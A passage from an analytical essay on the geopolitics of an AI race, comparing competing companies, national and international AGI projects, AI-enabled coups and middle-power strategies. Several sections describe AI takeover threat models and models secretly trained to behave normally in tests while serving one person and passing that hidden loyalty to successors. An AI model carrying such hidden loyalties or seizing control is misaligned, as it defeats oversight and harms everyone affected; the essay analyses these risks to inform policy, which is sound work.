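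The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The Brookings article names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 leaders of Chinese laboratories were openly discussing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that, on current assessments, China is not close to being first to automate AI research.

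The Communist Party has begun to discuss the subject too. In mid-November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

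A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reasons both to cooperate and to race. Aschenbrenner predicted that by the time the US and Chinese governments took the danger seriously, they would also realise how much power was at stake. The two countries agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, ChinaTechNews reports. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little more detail.

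On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese state does not seem to be racing to superintelligence. It could have a secret project, although its shortage of advanced chips would make a large one difficult. A race between two hostile governments therefore still seems avoidable.

### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that any team can be perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough, so in its model a single project with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. In reality, nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a world government with unlimited time might still fail. The model also leaves out the safety research that could discover how.

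Both models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. RAND assumes that governments can direct their countries' AI development, but Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court. Companies might continue in secret after an American president signed an agreement to slow down, or leading researchers might refuse to take part if the president ordered a faster race. Even after a merger, the old companies could keep competing for chips and the president's attention as departments of the same project.

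Neither model lets people learn from smaller accidents before the end of the race. RAND notes that if acceleration caused minor accidents, a public backlash could slow AI down and make racing less rewarding. A government answers to the public in a way a company does not, so it might respond more strongly. But it can also classify an accident as secret, and then nobody outside the project would learn from it.

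The two countries in RAND's model also have the same information and agree about the dangers, but real governments disagree about almost everything in the model, including whether AGI is near. Kreps and colleagues, in papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, consider whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone has AGI. In that period, a government may race because it has misread its rival, even if both would prefer to stop.

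The models also include only the racers' own gains and losses. A disaster would harm people in countries with no AI project, but in both models their losses don't affect how carefully anyone races.

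## Who bears the risk under each arrangement?

If an AI system escaped human control, a farmer in Kenya could lose as much as the engineers in California who built it. The farmer would have had no say in whether to take the risk. Other disasters would spread the harm less evenly, and changing who builds advanced AI can reduce one danger while increasing another.

An AI takeover would harm everyone, including the people in charge of the project, whereas a human takeover would benefit those who seized power. The new rulers might let most people live, and even live well, but nobody could remove them. A war between major powers could start before anyone had superintelligence, because a state that expected to lose the race might attack first. Such a war would also kill people in countries that had never joined the race.

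| Arrangement | Danger that grows most | Why | Who holds power if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | AI takeover | Rivals hurry and leave less time for safety work | Executives and shareholders, within the law |
| One national project | Human takeover | One chain of command has both the best AI and the armed forces | That state's leaders, and its voters if elections still bind them |
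| Rival national projects | War and AI takeover | Each state fears the other's victory, so one may attack and both may rush | The winning state, or both if neither gets far ahead |
| An international project | Conflict with states outside it | Excluded states may steal the technology, rush or attack | The member governments |

A country that chooses one of these arrangements may end up with another. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that if Western laboratories merged, China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal Western models. It might also blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down, or merge its own laboratories, so that there could soon be two rival national projects instead of one.

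### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could remove a check on people who want to seize power, which is that soldiers may refuse their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained their president and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

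Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the president, he could ignore an election result without needing help from anyone who might refuse.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve him when he needed it. If that model helped build its successors, it could give them the same hidden loyalty, and an army might then install those successors in thousands of machines. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so he would not need to control the whole army.

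A few people might keep the best systems for themselves, perhaps by arguing that wider access would be a security risk. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, none of whom would expose them to the press. If the army already relied on robots, hacking them might be enough to seize power. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would search with weaker AI than the plotters had used to hide them.

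Armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people, so a coup that depends on replacing soldiers is some way off. The danger from exclusive access could come sooner. The leading companies already have models they do not sell, and an intelligence explosion would greatly widen the gap between those models and everyone else's.

### What a state project changes

As long as companies own the best AI, a president has to get it from people who can say no, as Anthropic did to the Pentagon. A state project would give the president control of both the AI and the army.

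A single project would also remove people who might notice a plot. The staff of a rival laboratory know enough to recognise a rigged model and have a commercial reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson add that a president can supervise one project much more closely than several. The public would lose some power too. Competing companies have to sell good models widely and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its best model to itself and leave everyone else with much weaker tools.

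In return, a state project would lower other risks. The companies it absorbed would no longer race one another, and their executives would lose the chance to build up private power. Its security would probably be better too. But it would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more determined thieves, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think that merging the laboratories is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing a model than to stop China.

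Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the laboratories would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power so much. They are very unsure of this, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. The events of 2026 weaken their case a little, because the US government gained a great deal of influence over the laboratories without merging them. Keeping the companies separate may therefore preserve less independence than they hoped. Still, a company that can sue the government, as Anthropic did, has more independence than a government department.

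### Safeguards against a coup

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives and the head of state, seize power illegally. Independent experts would search the models for hidden loyalties. Several bodies would have access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that no small group had sole access. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model could not control all their equipment.

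The first of these safeguards requires a model to distinguish a coup from a lawful order. This is easy if a general asks for help arresting the legislature. It is much harder if a president declares an emergency, postpones an election and cites a law that seems to allow it. The safeguard would give no protection if the model never refused, but a model that refused too readily would be overruling an elected government.

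Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt a single state project's models and compete to sell them. The project would have to be open about what its AI could do and how risky it was. The government could also forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules requiring a monopoly to share power would hold. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly that does so loses very little. Its leaders would share power only because a policy required it, and they could change the policy. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that included a way to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances.

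### A sum with invented numbers

A state project could change the danger without reducing it, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that with several competing companies, the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent, and the chance of a human takeover if AI does not take over is 5 per cent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, which leaves a 24 per cent chance of disaster.

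Now suppose that a single state project is more careful, so the chance of an AI takeover falls to 12 per cent. But it also concentrates power, so the chance of a human takeover if AI does not take over rises to 15 per cent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.88 × 0.85, or about 75 per cent.

| | Several companies | One state project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 12% |
| Human takeover | 4% | 13.2% |
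| Either | 24% | 25.2% |

The total risk hardly changes, but the share that comes from a human takeover rises from a sixth to just over half. To match the companies' total, the state project would have to reduce the chance of an AI takeover to about 10.6 per cent.

This sum does not include the risk of war. If the chance of a major war, once the other two disasters had been avoided, were 3 per cent with companies and 8 per cent with a state project, the total risk of disaster would be about 26 and 31 per cent respectively. A state project that frightened its rivals could therefore be more dangerous even if it were better at keeping its AI under control.

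It also treats human and AI takeovers as separate events. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If a third of the human takeovers in the table ended with the AI in charge instead, the totals would stay the same, but the chance of an AI takeover would be about 21 per cent with companies and 16 per cent with a state project. The state project's advantage on AI takeover would shrink from 8 percentage points to about 5, and failed coups could shrink it further.

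People who agreed on every estimate could still disagree about which arrangement was better. Someone who expects an AI takeover to kill everyone may accept a higher risk of dictatorship to avoid it. Someone else may reply that a human takeover could be just as permanent, because no one could ever overthrow a dictator whose AI never disobeyed.

The risk also depends on where a person lives. Americans who fear a human takeover are afraid of losing a vote that people in other countries never had. Bostrom points out that an American national project would give those people no ownership or influence, even if it remained fully democratic. To many of them, even a project that worked as intended might look like a human takeover by Americans.

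### When a project becomes a government

William MacAskill's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) considers what could happen if the first project to build AGI succeeds in aligning it. Someone must decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written rules are unclear or need to change, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board could decide who else was allowed to build superintelligence or claim resources in space. The project would have become a world government without anyone planning it. The board would also decide whether to give the technology to political leaders or publish it.

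This is more likely if progress is fast, continues for a long time and does not depend on outside suppliers. MacAskill suggests that the project might even disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Fearon's arguments about submarines and hidden warheads make that doubtful for Russia or China, but a project would not have to disarm either of them to dominate countries without nuclear weapons.

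A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can watch what the company does and can take the company over. A national project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts essential for making chips until it shared its model. A coalition would be even harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

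The coalition is therefore the most likely to become a world government, but it is also the arrangement MacAskill would prefer in that role. Companies have never had to govern political power, and an AI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator. If one government in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist it. MacAskill stresses that he is describing only which arrangement the prospect of world government makes more desirable. Other considerations could outweigh that prospect.

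MacAskill would limit the coalition to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. He also thinks most of the benefit of sharing power comes early. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number represented 100-million-fold, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold.

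That is a reasonable way to measure how many moral views a government might hear, but a poor measure of fairness, because billions of people would still have no representation. They would face the same risk of an AI takeover as the coalition's members, and might be in more danger if the coalition mistreated outsiders.

MacAskill wants the coalition's first constitution to expire after a set number of years, as Intelsat's initial agreement did, so that people could design a better one with help from advanced AI. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. One vote per country would give someone in Iceland nearly 900 times as much influence as an American. But MacAskill admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

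Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an American-led "Intelsat for AGI" that would share its benefits with non-members. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable of the feasible options. But he worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions, and thinks well-regulated companies might concentrate power less. Hadshar and Davidson have much the same worry about a merger. A coalition would prevent a single president from commanding the project, but the project would still have no competitor to expose its mistakes or force it to share its best models.

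### Countries without a frontier developer

Countries outside the leading projects have some influence, though less than the risks might justify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, rules or regional standing give it some influence over how companies use AI. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate a model's development abroad, but it can decide what a company must prove before selling the model in its market. These requirements are useful protection against bad products, but they would do little about an intelligence explosion in an American laboratory, which could finish before the company had anything new to sell.

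The events of June 2026 showed how little control these countries have even over the models they use. Anthropic had announced that it would extend Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that a middle power's best response depends on how fast AI advances and how much better the leading systems are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the motive and the means to restrict access to the leading systems. A middle power would then need a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has one in ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Phillips-Robins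 et al. consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most.

Under a plan in Forethought's newsletter, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European democracies would help the United States compete with China in return for access to the best AI. If Washington refused, they would be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could also build data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and use so much of their AI that cutting off access would be expensive. Later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

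The plan assumes access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. Businesses have to combine AI with factories, skilled workers and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the profit could go to the people who own those other things. But a threat to sell to China could also persuade Washington its allies were unreliable, and a threat to destroy data centres could lead to war.

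*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that if progress is fast and nobody coordinates, the race will end in one state's dominance, loss of control or a major war. A middle power that simply supports one superpower makes what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It depends on its patron winning the race, keeping control of its AI and avoiding a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no defence if the patron later violated its sovereignty.

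Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some control over the technology they use. Allied democracies could build their own frontier models, perhaps for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or two and a half times what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, so a group of rich countries could afford it. Building these models would also add another competitor to the race. A coalition could instead use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to accept a halt with inspections.

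Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower. These two are in tension, because a country that makes something essential can bargain with either superpower but gives up some of that freedom if it commits itself to one.

Giving middle powers more influence also has drawbacks. Those listed in the Forethought plan include a greater chance of war, stronger competition to build dangerous technology, and more difficulty controlling biological weapons. But if there were more independent democracies, the failure of American democracy would not be a failure for the whole world.

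Most countries control no chokepoint and have little money to invest. In principle, they could still use some of the methods Bostrom lists for foreign governments. They could regulate AI within their borders, or sue in American courts if a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to serve some public purpose) neglected its mission. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their territory. But a small, poor country is unlikely to put much pressure on an AI company with any of these methods.

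Ordinary citizens can vote, protest, boycott a company's products or refuse to work for it. Boycotts and refusals to work would be much less effective if AI replaced workers and the company no longer needed the public's money. Citizens of the leading country would keep their votes for longer, unless someone used the AI to stage a coup.

Bostrom offers one reason for outsiders to be less worried. If superintelligence makes the resources of space available, an owner of 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1 per cent of them, enough for every living person to have about ten solar systems. If there were several such owners, only one would need to be slightly generous. Bostrom doubts that this prospect would reassure many governments today, and people who depend on generosity have no protection if the owner changes their mind.

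### Bargains that have to come early

Outsiders would be safer with a guarantee that bound the winner in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they won. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. For example, if the value of resources is the square root of the share held, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2.

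Once one country has won, it gains nothing by giving away its share, so both countries have to agree while the result is uncertain. The same is true within a country. Almost every American might now support a rule against one person taking complete control of the government, but people who expected to become that person would resist it.

The winner would also have to be unable to break its promise. The plan in Forethought's newsletter is to build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, while leaving the United States free to become as rich as it likes. The promise would be binding only if no future American government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. To guarantee against a human takeover in this way, Americans would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which would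 result in an AI takeover if that AI turned out to be misaligned.

Under the plan, any such transfer of control would therefore probably be gradual. Middle powers could start with smaller demands, such as publication of the rules that govern the AI used by the US government and a requirement that powerful military AI obey international law. They would have to make these demands while the United States still needed their chips.
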